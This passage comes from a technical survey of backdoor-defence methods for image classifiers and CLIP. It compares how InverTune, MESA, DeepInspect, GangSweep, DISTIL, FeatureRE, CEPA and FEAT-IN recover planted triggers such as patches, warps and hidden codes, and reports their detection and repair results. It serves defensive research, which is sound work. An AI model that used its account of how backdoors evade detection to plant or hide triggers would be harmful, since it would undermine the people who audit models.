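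The detection counts suggest that, in at least some networks, the warp backdoor does make the target label easier to reach with a small mask. Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of the 20 WaNet networks and only 1 of the 20 clean ones, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. K-arm flagged 9 WaNet networks and no clean ones, but TABOR flagged 3 of each.

### The counter-claim from InverTune

*InverTune*, a later method by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), still uses a mask and a pattern but does much better on WaNet. They claim that this formula can rebuild "complex, spatially distributed triggers and even global transformations" if the search has better guidance.

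They work with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training places a picture's embedding near those of captions that describe it. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with the embedding of one caption per class and picks the closest. In the main tests, the attacker's target class was "mushroom".

InverTune first looks for the target label. It computes a universal adversarial perturbation without choosing a label in advance, applies it to clean pictures, and picks the class that gains the most predictions. On the WaNet model, the correct label, "mushroom", gained 26.38 percentage points, while "agaric", a similar class, gained 25.99.

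The method then searches for a mask and a pattern for that label only. It therefore has no need to compare mask sizes between labels, and a large trigger can't fail the size test. The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

5·L(align) + 0.5·L(embed) + 1·L(similar) + 0.01·|m|

L(align) is small when the altered picture's embedding is close to the target caption and far from the other captions. L(embed) is the distance between the embeddings of the altered picture and the original. L(similar) measures how different the two pictures look, and |m| is the size of the mask, as before.

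The recovered triggers came close to the attackers' own in success rate:

| Trigger | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 87.73% | 83.73% |
| Blended pattern | 96.35% | 90.21% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 82.57% | 76.38% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 96.18% | 90.81% |

The WaNet result challenges the view that mask-and-pattern search can't handle warps, and a control test in the published version strengthens that challenge. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same search on a clean CLIP model, and the recovered triggers succeeded on only 0.06% of pictures for one label and 0.17% for another. So the search doesn't simply find a change that would work on any model.

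The guidance terms also matter, mostly for the spread-out triggers. Without L(embed), success on WaNet fell from 90.81% to 37.33%, while on the patch it rose slightly, from 83.73% to 86.63%. Removing L(similar) had much the same effect. A plausible explanation is that these terms penalise adding features of the target class to the image, because such changes would greatly alter its appearance and embedding. If so, they steer the search away from the class features that Xu and colleagues worried about.

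Mask size remains a problem. When Sun and colleagues raised the weight of the mask-size penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, success fell from 90.81% to 20.03% on WaNet, from 76.38% to 0.05% on the stripes, and to 43.32% on the patch. InverTune evidently needs a large mask for the spread-out triggers, which the low penalty allows, so a search that must keep the mask small would miss most of them.

The four-pixel example shows that no mask and pattern can rebuild a warp, however good the guidance. Sun and colleagues support their claim with pictures in which the recovered triggers for the blend, the stripes and WaNet extend over several regions, as the planted ones do. But a pattern can be spread out without being a warp. In the published version, Sun and colleagues describe the recovered patterns for these attacks as "irregular yet distinct" and write that the aim is to activate the backdoor, not to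 copy the trigger physically.

That may be enough to repair the model. After Sun and colleagues used the recovered trigger to retrain the affected neurons, the original WaNet trigger succeeded on 0.09% of pictures, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.64% to 54.76%. When they used the universal perturbation instead, the WaNet trigger still succeeded 25.74% of the time, so the recovered trigger worked better for removing the backdoor than a general-purpose perturbation.

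They also trained two backdoors to resist the search. The recovered triggers succeeded 95.77% of the time against one and 63.51% against the other, and the repair cut both backdoors' success rates to 0.13% or less. Both were versions of BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch, so these results don't show what would happen with a warp built to resist the method.

The 90.81% for InverTune and the 61.9% for Neural Cleanse are not directly comparable, because the models and image sizes differed, and InverTune had 50,000 clean images while Neural Cleanse had 100 in the UNICORN tests. Only the WaNet result supports the claim about "global transformations", because the blend and the stripes are fixed patterns, which Neural Cleanse already recovers about 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues did not test colour filters, BppAttack or the input-aware attack.

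## Can a generative model learn the whole set of patterns that set off a backdoor?

Neural Cleanse returns one pattern for each label, but a backdoor usually responds to many. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a backdoor triggered by a 3 × 3 pixel patch in a CIFAR-10 network, then searched for the patch repeatedly from different random starts. The recovered patches differed between runs and together formed a continuous set. Many of them triggered the backdoor more often than the attacker's own patch.

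Qiao and colleagues conclude that the network generalises from the trigger in its training data, so other patterns also set off the backdoor. They define a "valid trigger distribution" over all the patterns that work, with more effective patterns given higher probability. The attacker's trigger is one point in this distribution. For a checkerboard trigger, the distribution split into separate clusters. The checkerboard, its black-and-white inverse and some patterns in between all set off the backdoor.

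Learning the whole set of patterns matters more for repair than for detection. A defender can identify the target label from any effective pattern, but retraining the network to ignore one recovered pattern may leave the attacker's own pattern working. The alternative triggers that researchers described in 2026 raise the same problem.

### How MESA learns a set without examples

A generative model turns random numbers into new examples of something, such as faces, and normally learns from real ones. A defender has no working triggers to learn from and can only propose patterns and test them on the network. Testing every pattern is impossible, because even a 3 × 3 colour patch is made up of 27 numbers. Qiao and colleagues' method, MESA (max-entropy staircase approximator), learns from a limited number of these tests.

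Let s(t) be the success rate of pattern t, and p(t) its probability density in the trigger distribution. MESA assumes that s(t) = g(p(t)), where g is an increasing function, so more effective patterns have a higher density. The defender can choose g.

MESA approximates s with a staircase. The defender sets N thresholds, βᵢ = i/N, and for each one considers the set of patterns whose success rate exceeds it. With ten thresholds, a pattern that works 73% of the time belongs to the seven sets for thresholds 0.1 to 0.7, so the staircase approximates its success rate as 7/10, which is within one step of the true rate. More thresholds make the steps smaller.

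For each threshold, MESA trains a generator Gᵢ to produce every pattern in its set equally often from random numbers z. A weighted mix of the generators rebuilds the staircase. Generators for larger sets need larger weights because they spread their output over more patterns. To obtain the density p instead of the success rate s, the weights also need a factor that depends on g.

A generator could meet its threshold by producing the same good pattern every time. To prevent this, MESA maximises the entropy of the generator's output, which measures how spread out the output is. Among distributions confined to a set, the one that covers it evenly has the highest entropy.

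Entropy is hard to compute for outputs with many dimensions. MESA therefore estimates mutual information, which measures how much a pattern reveals about the random numbers that produced it. A second network, T, receives a pattern together with some random numbers. In matching pairs, the numbers z produced the pattern, and in the other pairs, the numbers z′ are unrelated to it. The estimate is

Î = average of T(t, z) − log( average of exp T(t, z′) )

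and T learns to make it as large as possible. If the generator always produced the same pattern, T could not tell the two kinds of pair apart, and Î would be zero. Strictly speaking, mutual information equals entropy here only for discrete outputs, so for continuous pixel values Î is a practical substitute.

Each generator then minimises

max(0, βᵢ − s(Gᵢ(z))) − α·Î

The first term penalises patterns that fall short of the threshold and is zero for all others, so above the threshold only variety counts. Here s is the average probability that the network gives the target label. It replaces the success rate, which changes in jumps and so provides no gradient. α sets how much variety counts. When it was too small, the generator produced only a few different patches, and when it was too large, many patches no longer worked. Qiao and colleagues settled on 0.1.

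### What retraining on the samples achieved

There are 512 black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour-swapped copies count as the same patch. Qiao and colleagues planted each of the 51 in a separate CIFAR-10 network by poisoning 1% of the training pictures, with the patch at a random position.

They ran MESA for every label to find the target label. On average, the generated patches succeeded more than 94.3% of the time for the true target and less than 5.8% for the other labels. They then retrained each network for ten passes through the data, pasting newly sampled patches on about 1% of the pictures and keeping the correct labels.

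Before the repair, the attackers' patches succeeded between 92.3% and 99.8% of the time. Retraining with the generator for a threshold of 0.9 cut this to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining with the attacker's actual patch, which no real defender has, did only slightly better, with an average of 2.4%. Retraining on a single recovered patch did about as well for some triggers, but in the worst run the attacker's patch still succeeded 51.4% of the time. None of these repairs reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

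The experiments support the idea of a trigger distribution better than they support the full staircase method. Qiao and colleagues used only three thresholds (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9) and either picked one generator or mixed all three in roughly equal shares. They never specified g, so they did not reconstruct the density.

MESA also assumes that the trigger is a patch of known size that replaces the pixels beneath it, which a defender rarely knows. The search and retraining used 8,000 clean pictures. Qiao and colleagues suggest larger generators with a transparency value for each pixel, which would handle patches of unknown shape but could not produce a warp.

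Other kinds of trigger presumably have distributions too, but an attacker can make them narrower. WaNet, for example, trains the network to ignore warps other than the trigger.

### Working without clean pictures

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for clean images. It first builds a substitute for the training data by model inversion, which adjusts an image's pixels until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high probability, and repeats this for every class.

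They then train a conditional generator, which takes random numbers z and a label y and returns a change to add to a picture:

F(x) = x + G(z, y)

The training loss has three parts. The first is small when the network gives the altered picture the label y. The second, borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs), is meant to keep altered pictures indistinguishable from the originals, using the suspect network to tell them apart. The third penalises changes whose total size exceeds a limit. Chen, Fu and colleagues weight the parts so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time, then flag any label that needs an unusually small change. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, describes this procedure as much the same as Neural Cleanse, except that a generative network produces the candidate triggers.

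In tests with square and watermark triggers, DeepInspect flagged all five backdoored networks and none of the clean ones. Retraining the backdoored networks on the triggers it generated and the rebuilt pictures reduced the attackers' success rates from at least 97.4% to between 7.4% and 9.7%. When real clean pictures replaced the rebuilt ones, the rate fell to about 3%.

Because one generator handles every label, the method saves time when there are many labels. It was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on face recognisers that distinguish 2,622 people, but slower on digits and traffic signs. However, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a follow-up to DeepInspect, reports the drawback that running time rises steeply for large models.

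Chen, Fu and colleagues describe the generator as learning the probability distribution of triggers, but their loss does not reward variety as MESA's does. A generator that ignored z and returned one pattern per label could satisfy all three parts of the loss. The repair results show that the generated patterns were close enough to the planted squares and watermarks for the repair, but they do not show that the patterns covered the whole distribution.

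They also call the method "black-box" because it uses only the network's confidence scores. But training the generator requires knowing how each pixel affects those scores, and a defender without the network's weights would have to estimate this from many queries.

### Generators that see the picture

The generators in MESA and DeepInspect receive random numbers but not the input image. They can produce many patterns, but each one is a static trigger.

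The four-pixel warp from the previous section subtracts 1 from the third pixel of [0, 0, 1, 1] but adds 1 to the third pixel of [1, 1, 0, 0]. A generator that takes only noise as input could produce both changes, but it could not match each one to the right row. Taking the row as input would let a generator compute the correct change.

Feeding the picture to the generator gives F(x) = x + G(x), which can express a warp, a filter or a sample-specific trigger. The U-Net generators in later feature-space methods also take the picture as input. Without added noise, however, such a generator always changes a given picture in the same way, so it does not sample a distribution. It can also compute an ordinary adversarial example for each picture, which would fool a clean network too. The defender therefore needs a way to tell a backdoor from an adversarial example.

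*GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) trains one generator per candidate label to make small changes to pictures so that the classifier assigns them that label, then checks whether the changes are consistent across pictures. On a digit classifier with a triangle trigger, the generator for the target label drew nearly the same mark on a 2 and a 6, and the mark resembled the triangle. For a label without a backdoor, the marks were irregular and differed between the two digits.

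GangSweep measures this consistency in several ways:

- Persistence is how often a change made for one picture also works on other pictures of the same class. A label becomes suspicious above 90%.
- Shift variance is the variance of φ(x + G(x)) − φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. It tends to be low for a backdoor, because the trigger moves the scores in the same way each time.
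- Shift distance is max φ(x + G(x)) − max φ(x), the rise in the highest score. A backdoor tends to push the target's score up strongly, while an adversarial example often does only enough to change the answer.

If any label passes the persistence test, the method averages how unusual the two shifts are and flags a label when the average exceeds 2. Zhu and colleagues call these feature-space shifts, but they measure them in the head's class scores, not in an inner layer's activations.

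Each measure is unreliable on its own. On a CIFAR-10 network with four triggers for one target label, persistence flagged four of the ten labels and shift variance flagged none. The combined index flagged the right label, but its value of 2.27 was only just above the threshold.

GangSweep did better than Neural Cleanse on large, faint and multiple triggers. With logos from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, GangSweep found the target label every time, while Neural Cleanse missed it for the two largest. With a logo covering the whole picture, GangSweep's index fell from 8.47 to 2.10 as the logo's transparency rose from 0.1 to 0.6, so it might have missed a fainter logo. Neural Cleanse singled out the target label only at the lowest transparency.

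Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion works poorly when several triggers share a target label. Zhu and colleagues tested networks with one, two and four such triggers, and one with a trigger that appeared at random in either bottom corner. After retraining on GangSweep's output, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in all four tests. On a small set of ImageNet pictures, retraining lowered the trigger's success rate from 76.8% to 9.6%.

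These were all patches and logos. GangSweep's generator could produce a different trigger for each picture, but the persistence test would tend to reject triggers from the input-aware attack, because a trigger made for one picture fails on others. GangSweep might still detect that attack if its generator found a single change that works on most pictures, as Universal Soldier did on input-aware networks.

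### Guiding a diffusion model with the suspect network

In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) argue that searches over pixels often produce adversarial noise, which fools both clean and backdoored networks. They restrict the search with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at each step. They use OpenAI's GLIDE, trained on about 64 million pictures, and run it for 50 steps.

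The suspect classifier steers each step. For a source class yₛ and a candidate target yₜ, the next picture is drawn from a normal distribution with mean

μ(x) + Σ(x)·∇ log( f(yₜ | x) / f(yₛ | x) ) + λ·η

where x is the current, half-finished picture and f(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives label y. The diffusion model would move to μ(x) on its own. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing the pixels most quickly raises the target's probability relative to the source's, and Σ(x), the variance of the step, scales it. The last term adds random noise η with strength λ, because small disturbances tend to break adversarial patterns.

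If the classifier assigns the target label a probability of at least 95% for the finished picture δ, δ becomes the candidate trigger. Otherwise the process starts again, up to five times. To score δ, the defender adds it to held-out pictures of the source class and averages f(yₜ | x + δ) − f(yₛ | x + δ). The defender then uses the highest score over all pairs of classes to decide whether to classify the network as backdoored.

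The method that Mirzaei and colleagues call "data-free" needs no data for generation, but it does need clean pictures of the source classes for scoring.

Testing every pair of source and target classes is slow, since even ten classes make 90 pairs. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one whose average features are least similar to the target's. Networks have up to 130 classes in the last classifier test set from TrojAI, the US research programme that Reese and colleagues describe. *DISTIL*'s supplement reports that the faster version cut the average time per network on that set from 14.4 hours to 0.2. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 75.6%.

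DISTIL produces a single picture δ for each pair of source and target classes and adds it to every picture of the source class. Like a generator fed only noise, it cannot represent a warp or a sample-specific trigger, so it can detect such a backdoor only if some fixed picture also sets it off.

Mirzaei and colleagues report that this often works. Their detection accuracies on CIFAR-10 include:

| Trigger | DISTIL | BTI-DBF | UNICORN | Neural Cleanse |
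|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 94.9% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 84.4% | 86.8% | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 88.7% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 62.5% |
| Input-aware | 93.2% | 79.2% | 73.1% | 58.1% |
| Hidden code (ISSBA) | 90.3% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 66.1% |

Of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, DISTIL did worst on the warping attack. BTI-DBF did slightly better than DISTIL against warping on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The comparison may understate BTI-DBF's performance, because Mirzaei and colleagues used 1% of the clean data, a fifth of what BTI-DBF normally uses.

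DISTIL was less reliable at identifying the target label. On traffic signs, it identified the right label for 75% of the warp backdoors, 70% of the input-aware ones and 65% of those with a hidden code. Its detection accuracy for the input-aware attack on that dataset was 91.3%, so it probably flagged some backdoored models correctly but identified the wrong target label.

After retraining with DISTIL's triggers, attack success rates on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.7% to 10.5% for WaNet and from 94.6% to 7.4% for the input-aware attack. But retraining on clean pictures alone can also weaken a backdoor, and the comparison doesn't include a network retrained that way. Neural Cleanse detected the warp poorly but still cut WaNet's success rate to 14.3%. The recovered trigger seems to matter more against BppAttack, whose success rate was 97.6% after retraining with Neural Cleanse's trigger and 9.0% with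 DISTIL's.

### Does a natural-image prior suit a trigger that looks like noise?

GLIDE learned to produce realistic pictures, so DISTIL's search favours patterns that could appear in them. This preference, called a prior, seems poorly suited to finding ISSBA's faint noise or the speckle that BppAttack's rounding leaves, because diffusion models like GLIDE learn to remove noise.

DISTIL detects these two triggers less often than patches, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The prior may not be the cause, since Neural Cleanse has no such prior and its accuracy on the same two triggers also fell, by 9 to 14 points.

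The classifier's guidance can also override the generative model's prior. When Mirzaei and colleagues ran DISTIL on clean networks, it produced noisy, unstructured patterns. They take this as evidence that the method does not invent triggers. But a real trigger might also look like noise, so a defender should rely on the score rather than on how the pattern looks.

A prior for natural pictures may also make the search more likely to return features of the target class, such as parts of a horse, instead of the trigger. Reese and colleagues warn that trigger inversion in general works poorly when a trigger resembles ordinary content. DISTIL's score guards against mistaking class features for a trigger only if those features change the predictions less than a real trigger does.

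The best evidence that the diffusion model helps comes from the TrojAI networks. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced it with a direct search over pixels, giving both versions clean pictures, accuracy on the last test set fell from 83.9% to 57.4%. Leaving out the added noise cost only 1 to 4 points across the six sets. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, or one trained on LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, did nearly as well as GLIDE, so the choice of training pictures seems to matter little. (The supplement gives DISTIL's main TrojAI results as AUROC, the chance that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one, while the paper itself calls the same numbers accuracy.)

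The triggers in those networks are coloured polygons and Instagram-style filters. Mirzaei and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on warps or hidden codes, so it is unclear whether the diffusion model helps with those triggers or a pixel search with the same scoring would do as well.

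## Can the trigger be found among the network's internal features?

GangSweep distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example by checking whether a change made for one picture works on others. FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, checks for consistency in the network's features instead. The pixel changes may differ from picture to picture, but if the network treats them all as one trigger, some of the resulting features should be alike.

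### What triggered pictures have in common

A trigger works whatever else the image shows. Wang and colleagues reason that there must therefore be a few activations that, once set to the trigger's values, make the head output the target label regardless of the other activations.

Take a network with only four features, a₁ to a₄, whose head computes three scores:

- first class: a₁ + a₂
- second class: a₂ + a₃
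- target class: 2·a₄

Suppose the first three features lie between 0 and 3 on clean pictures. Then the first two scores never exceed 6. A trigger that sets a₄ to 5 gives the target class a score of 10, so the network assigns every picture with the trigger to that class. For example, a clean picture with features (3, 1, 0, 0) has scores 4, 1 and 0, and the network assigns it to the first class. With the trigger, its features become (3, 1, 0, 5) and its scores become 4, 1 and 10.

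FeatureRE describes this with a feature mask m, which marks the activations that belong to the backdoor, and a pattern t, which holds their values. Here m = (0, 0, 0, 1) and t = (0, 0, 0, 5). The features of triggered pictures all lie in the set

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

which contains every list of features that agrees with t wherever the mask is 1. The notation is the same as in Neural Cleanse, but m and t now refer to activations, not pixels.

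Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane. A hyperplane has exactly one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a flat sheet of paper in a room, and a single equation defines it. That fits the example, where a₄ = 5 leaves the other three features free. But each further activation in the mask adds an equation and removes a dimension. FeatureRE's mask may cover 5% of the features, or about 410 of the 8,192 in a ResNet-18, which would leave H with about 7,782 dimensions instead of 8,191. H is therefore in general a lower-dimensional flat subspace. The loose name doesn't affect the method, but it makes the claim easy to underestimate, since hundreds of activations may have to take nearly the same values in every triggered picture.

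To check the idea, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using six attacks that included a patch, a filter, WaNet and the input-aware attack. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a calculation contributes to the result, to pick out the 3% of neurons in each network that mattered most to the backdoor. They then plotted clean and triggered pictures on three axes. Two captured the main variation among clean pictures, and the third showed the combined size of the chosen neurons' activations. Most triggered pictures had similar values on the third axis, unlike the clean pictures.

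The plot supports a weaker claim than the one in the formula. The activation pairs (5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same combined size but differ in both values. Choosing the neurons also required triggered images, which a defender doesn't have. The plot is a reason to try the method, but only the detection tests can show whether it works.

### Why a search over features alone is too loose

The obvious next step would be to run Neural Cleanse's search on activations instead of pixels:

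minimise over m and t:  L( B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t), yₜ )

This would succeed for almost any label of almost any network. In a clean network, a₄ might be the feature that responds to aeroplane wings. Setting it to 5 would still make the network classify every picture as an aeroplane, because the head uses that feature to identify aeroplanes.

Limiting the size of the activations doesn't solve this, because activations have no natural scale, while pixel values always lie between 0 and 255. Wang and colleagues point out that one can rescale a network's weights without changing its output. For example, doubling A's outputs and halving the head's weights would leave every prediction the same but change the trigger's value from 5 to 10. The search could also return activations that no image produces.

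FeatureRE therefore searches for the features and the image change together. Its trigger generator F is a U-Net, a network that condenses a picture and then expands it back to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The pattern t is no longer free. It is the average of the masked features over the generator's pictures:

t = average of m ⊙ A(F(x))

The defender can now put limits on the pictures as well as on the features. In the aeroplane example, F would have to raise a₄ to nearly 5 on every picture while hardly changing the pixels. A planted trigger does this, but without one F might have to draw wings on the pictures to raise a₄ that far.

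### The search step by step

FeatureRE minimises the same loss as above, but over F and m, with t computed from F. Three limits apply:

- **Image change:** the mean squared difference between F(x) and x must not exceed 0.15. FeatureRE measures this after scaling the pixels by their typical spread. On CIFAR-10 it permits a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255.
- **Feature spread:** across the altered pictures, the standard deviation of the masked features must not exceed 0.25.
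- **Mask size:** the mask must not cover more than 5% of the features.

Each limit works as a penalty. When a quantity exceeds its limit, FeatureRE adds it to the loss, and adjusts its weight during the search until the limit holds. For one candidate label, the search runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures x, and compute the features of x and of F(x).
2. Average the masked features of the altered pictures to get t, and paste t into the clean pictures' features.
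3. Adjust F so that the head gives the pasted features the candidate label, with penalties for image change and feature spread.
4. Recompute the loss and adjust m, with a penalty for mask size.
5. Repeat for up to 400 rounds.

Finally, the defender pastes t into the features of clean pictures and counts how often the head gives the candidate label. If it does so for more than 80% of the pictures, the defender flags the label and the network.

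FeatureRE loops over every pair of source and target classes, which makes 90 pairs for ten classes. Neural Cleanse looks for one label that stands out from the median, but FeatureRE judges each pair separately, so having ten target labels doesn't hide an all-to-all backdoor. To save time, FeatureRE uses K-arm's scheduler, which devotes most of the computation to the most promising labels. A scan took about 9 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 hours on a 200-class ImageNet subset.

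The limits don't exclude all adversarial examples. The limit on feature spread makes it hard to fool the network differently for each picture, but a universal adversarial perturbation could still pass. Wang and colleagues therefore add an existing test that separates planted triggers from such perturbations. The results below are for the limits and the test combined, and Wang and colleagues do not report the number of false alarms without the test.

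The 80% rule also has a gap because it scores the pasted features rather than the generator's pictures. Suppose F turned the picture with features (3, 1, 0, 0) into one with features (8, 3, 0, 5). Pasting a₄ = 5 into the original features gives the target label, so the rule counts a success. But the altered picture scores 11 for the first class and 10 for the target, so it would not set off the backdoor. FeatureRE can therefore flag a network correctly without finding a picture change that sets off the backdoor.

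### How many backdoors FeatureRE detected

Wang and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet-18 networks for each of four attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean pictures per class. They compared FeatureRE with DeepInspect, K-arm and ABS. ABS is an older method that stimulates inner neurons to find which ones push the network towards a label. The percentages are detection accuracies over the 40 networks for each attack.

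| Trigger | Backdoored networks that FeatureRE flagged | FeatureRE | ABS | DeepInspect | K-arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 of 20 | 98% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Instagram filter | 18 of 20 | 93% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 18 of 20 | 93% | 78% | 73% | 73% |
| Input-aware | 19 of 20 | 95% | 58% | 55% | 55% |

FeatureRE also flagged one of the 20 clean networks in each row. Its lead is largest on the input-aware attack, where K-arm flagged only 2 of the 20 backdoored networks. That result fits the argument for searching in feature space, since the attack gives each picture its own pixel pattern. However, Universal Soldier found every input-aware backdoor in its own test with a single mask and pattern, so a pixel search can work on this attack too.

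The other tests were smaller, with ten clean and ten backdoored networks each. FeatureRE flagged 8 of the 10 warp backdoors on traffic signs and 9 of 10 on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 9 of 10 all-to-all backdoors, all 10 with SIG's stripes, and 8 of 10 from a clean-label attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean-label attack was harder to detect because it mixes the trigger's features with the benign ones. When an attacker poisons only pictures of the target class, training does less to separate the two.

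The test of FeatureRE against ISSBA's hidden code on the ImageNet subset used only five backdoored and five clean networks. FeatureRE flagged four of the backdoored networks and none of the clean ones, an accuracy of 90%, but one different result would change that figure by 10 points. Five clean networks also provide little evidence about the false alarm rate, since a method that wrongly flags a third of all clean networks would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the five.

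A test on a larger network, Wide-ResNet34, used 224 × 224-pixel pictures from ten ImageNet classes, with five backdoored networks for each of seven attacks. FeatureRE flagged 29 of the 35 backdoored networks and none of the five clean ones. It did worst on the all-to-all and clean-label backdoors, flagging 3 of 5 networks for each.

#### Limits, pictures and layers

Wang and colleagues tested different values of the three limits on the input-aware networks, and accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%. Looser limits caught more backdoors but caused more false alarms. With the image-change limit at 0.35 instead of 0.15, FeatureRE flagged all 20 backdoored networks, along with 3 clean ones. With the mask limit at 3% instead of 5%, it flagged no clean networks but missed 3 backdoors. The default limits gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy on these 40 networks. If Wang and colleagues chose the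 defaults using these networks, the results probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

The number of clean pictures matters more. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy with fewer than ten per class to overfitting. The spread limit compares only the pictures the defender has. With two or three, a U-Net can presumably find a separate small change for each that happens to produce matching features, which is weak evidence that it would do the same for other pictures.

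They also tried splitting the network into A and B at different layers. Averaged over the four attacks in the table, accuracy rose with depth:

| Layer after which A ends | Average detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9th | 86.5% |
| 11th | 87.75% |
| 13th | 89.5% |
| 15th | 94.0% |
| Last convolutional layer | 94.75% |

They attribute this to later layers separating different kinds of content more cleanly, so that the trigger's activations mix less with the rest. They argue that once a trigger separates from the benign features in one layer, it stays separate in all later ones, and that a backdoor that never separates lowers the model's accuracy or the attack's success rate. An attacker who controls the training can deliberately work against this separation, and Wang and colleagues tried such an attack.

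### Looking for a shared shift instead of shared values

*CEPA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Pennsylvania State University, drops both the mask and the generator. It assumes that a trigger shifts every image's features by roughly the same amount in the same direction. Such a trigger would add 5 to a₄, whereas the kind FeatureRE assumes would set a₄ to 5 whatever its earlier value.

For each candidate label, CEPA gives every clean picture x its own pixel change δₓ, and looks for one shift μ that all the changes cause in the features:

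minimise over all δₓ and μ:  average of [ −log p(yₜ | x + δₓ) + λ·‖A(x + δₓ) − A(x) − μ‖² ]

Here p(yₜ | x + δₓ) is the probability that the network gives the candidate label, and A is the part of the network up to a layer the defender chooses. The first term is small when the altered picture gets that label, and the second is small when the features of every picture have moved by nearly μ. For fixed pixel changes, the best μ is the average shift, so CEPA alternates between adjusting the pixels and recomputing that average. It increases λ, the weight on the second term, while more than 90% of the pictures get the candidate label, and reduces it when fewer do. CEPA sets no explicit limit on the pixel changes, but it starts them at zero.

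CEPA then measures how much the shifts vary around μ, written σ, and divides σ by the length of μ. Suppose two clean pictures in the four-feature network have features (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0), and a trigger raises a₄ by 4.9 in one and by 5.1 in the other. The average shift is 5, σ is 0.1, and the ratio is 0.02.

Without a backdoor, small pixel changes cannot raise a₄ that far, so each picture needs different activation changes to reach the target label. The first might become (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives the target class a score of 2 and its nearest rival a score of 1. The shifts are (−2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −2, 1). The only change they share is the increase in a₄, and the ratio is about 0.82.

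The two signs of a backdoor are a low ratio and a long μ. The trigger has to outweigh all the evidence for the picture's true class, so Li and colleagues expect it to need a large signal inside the network even when the pixel change is faint.

The evidence is thin. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 for each of four triggers and a single clean one, with ten pictures per class. They scored each label with Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, where values above 2 are suspicious:

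| Layer and measure | Patch | Warp (WaNet) | Faint chessboard | Blended pattern | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, length of μ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| 13, length of μ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

CEPA separates all four backdoors from the clean network at layer 5, but at layer 13 it fails to detect the chessboard backdoor. FeatureRE did best at the last convolutional layer, so a defender can't assume that one depth suits every method and trigger. Li and colleagues propose running CEPA on several layers and flagging a network if any score reaches 2. That rule would flag their own clean network, which scored 2.02 at layer 13, a result they call borderline. Testing more layers raises the chance of a false alarm, and one clean network is too few to estimate how often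 that happens.

With CEPA, the defender can still work back from μ to a change in the image, by searching for a pixel change that moves a new picture's features by μ. On pictures the first search had not used, these changes produced the target label 91.1% of the time for the patch, 88.9% for the blend, 81.1% for the warp and 93.3% for the chessboard. Li and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes and did not repeat the test with a shift taken from a clean network, so some of the success may come from ordinary adversarial changes. For the patch, at least, the recovered changes were in the same corner as the planted one, though they looked different.

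CEPA's scan took about 2 hours on CIFAR-10 and 40 hours on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, whereas training the CIFAR-10 network took 20 minutes. Li and colleagues still describe the method as scalable. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), apparently the published version of this work, reports favourable comparisons with a range of other defences.

The idea of a repeatable internal change has also been applied beyond inversion. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same hypothesis to correct a backdoored network's answers while the network is in use.

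### What a defender loses without a picture

FEAT-IN reconstructs only the trigger's features, not its pixels. Vrsnak, Subasic and Loncaric (2025) report in *Efficient Method for Robust Backdoor Detection and Removal in Feature Space* that it needs at most a tenth of the memory and computing time of other methods, including Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF. Part of this reduction probably comes from searching over features, which requires running only the network's head and not the many convolutional layers before it. When used to repair models, FEAT-IN cut attack success rates by about 10% more on average than the next-best method.

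It also works on inputs other than images. Vrsnak and colleagues applied it unchanged to a network that classifies short texts. A pixel search has no equivalent for text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a colour value can.

Investigators cannot see a trigger that is recovered as a list of activations. An image of the trigger, even an imperfect one, could show them that the network reacts to a yellow square, and they could then look for yellow squares in the training data or in pictures that users have submitted. The list also cannot be used on any other network, because even a second copy trained on the same data would arrange its features differently.

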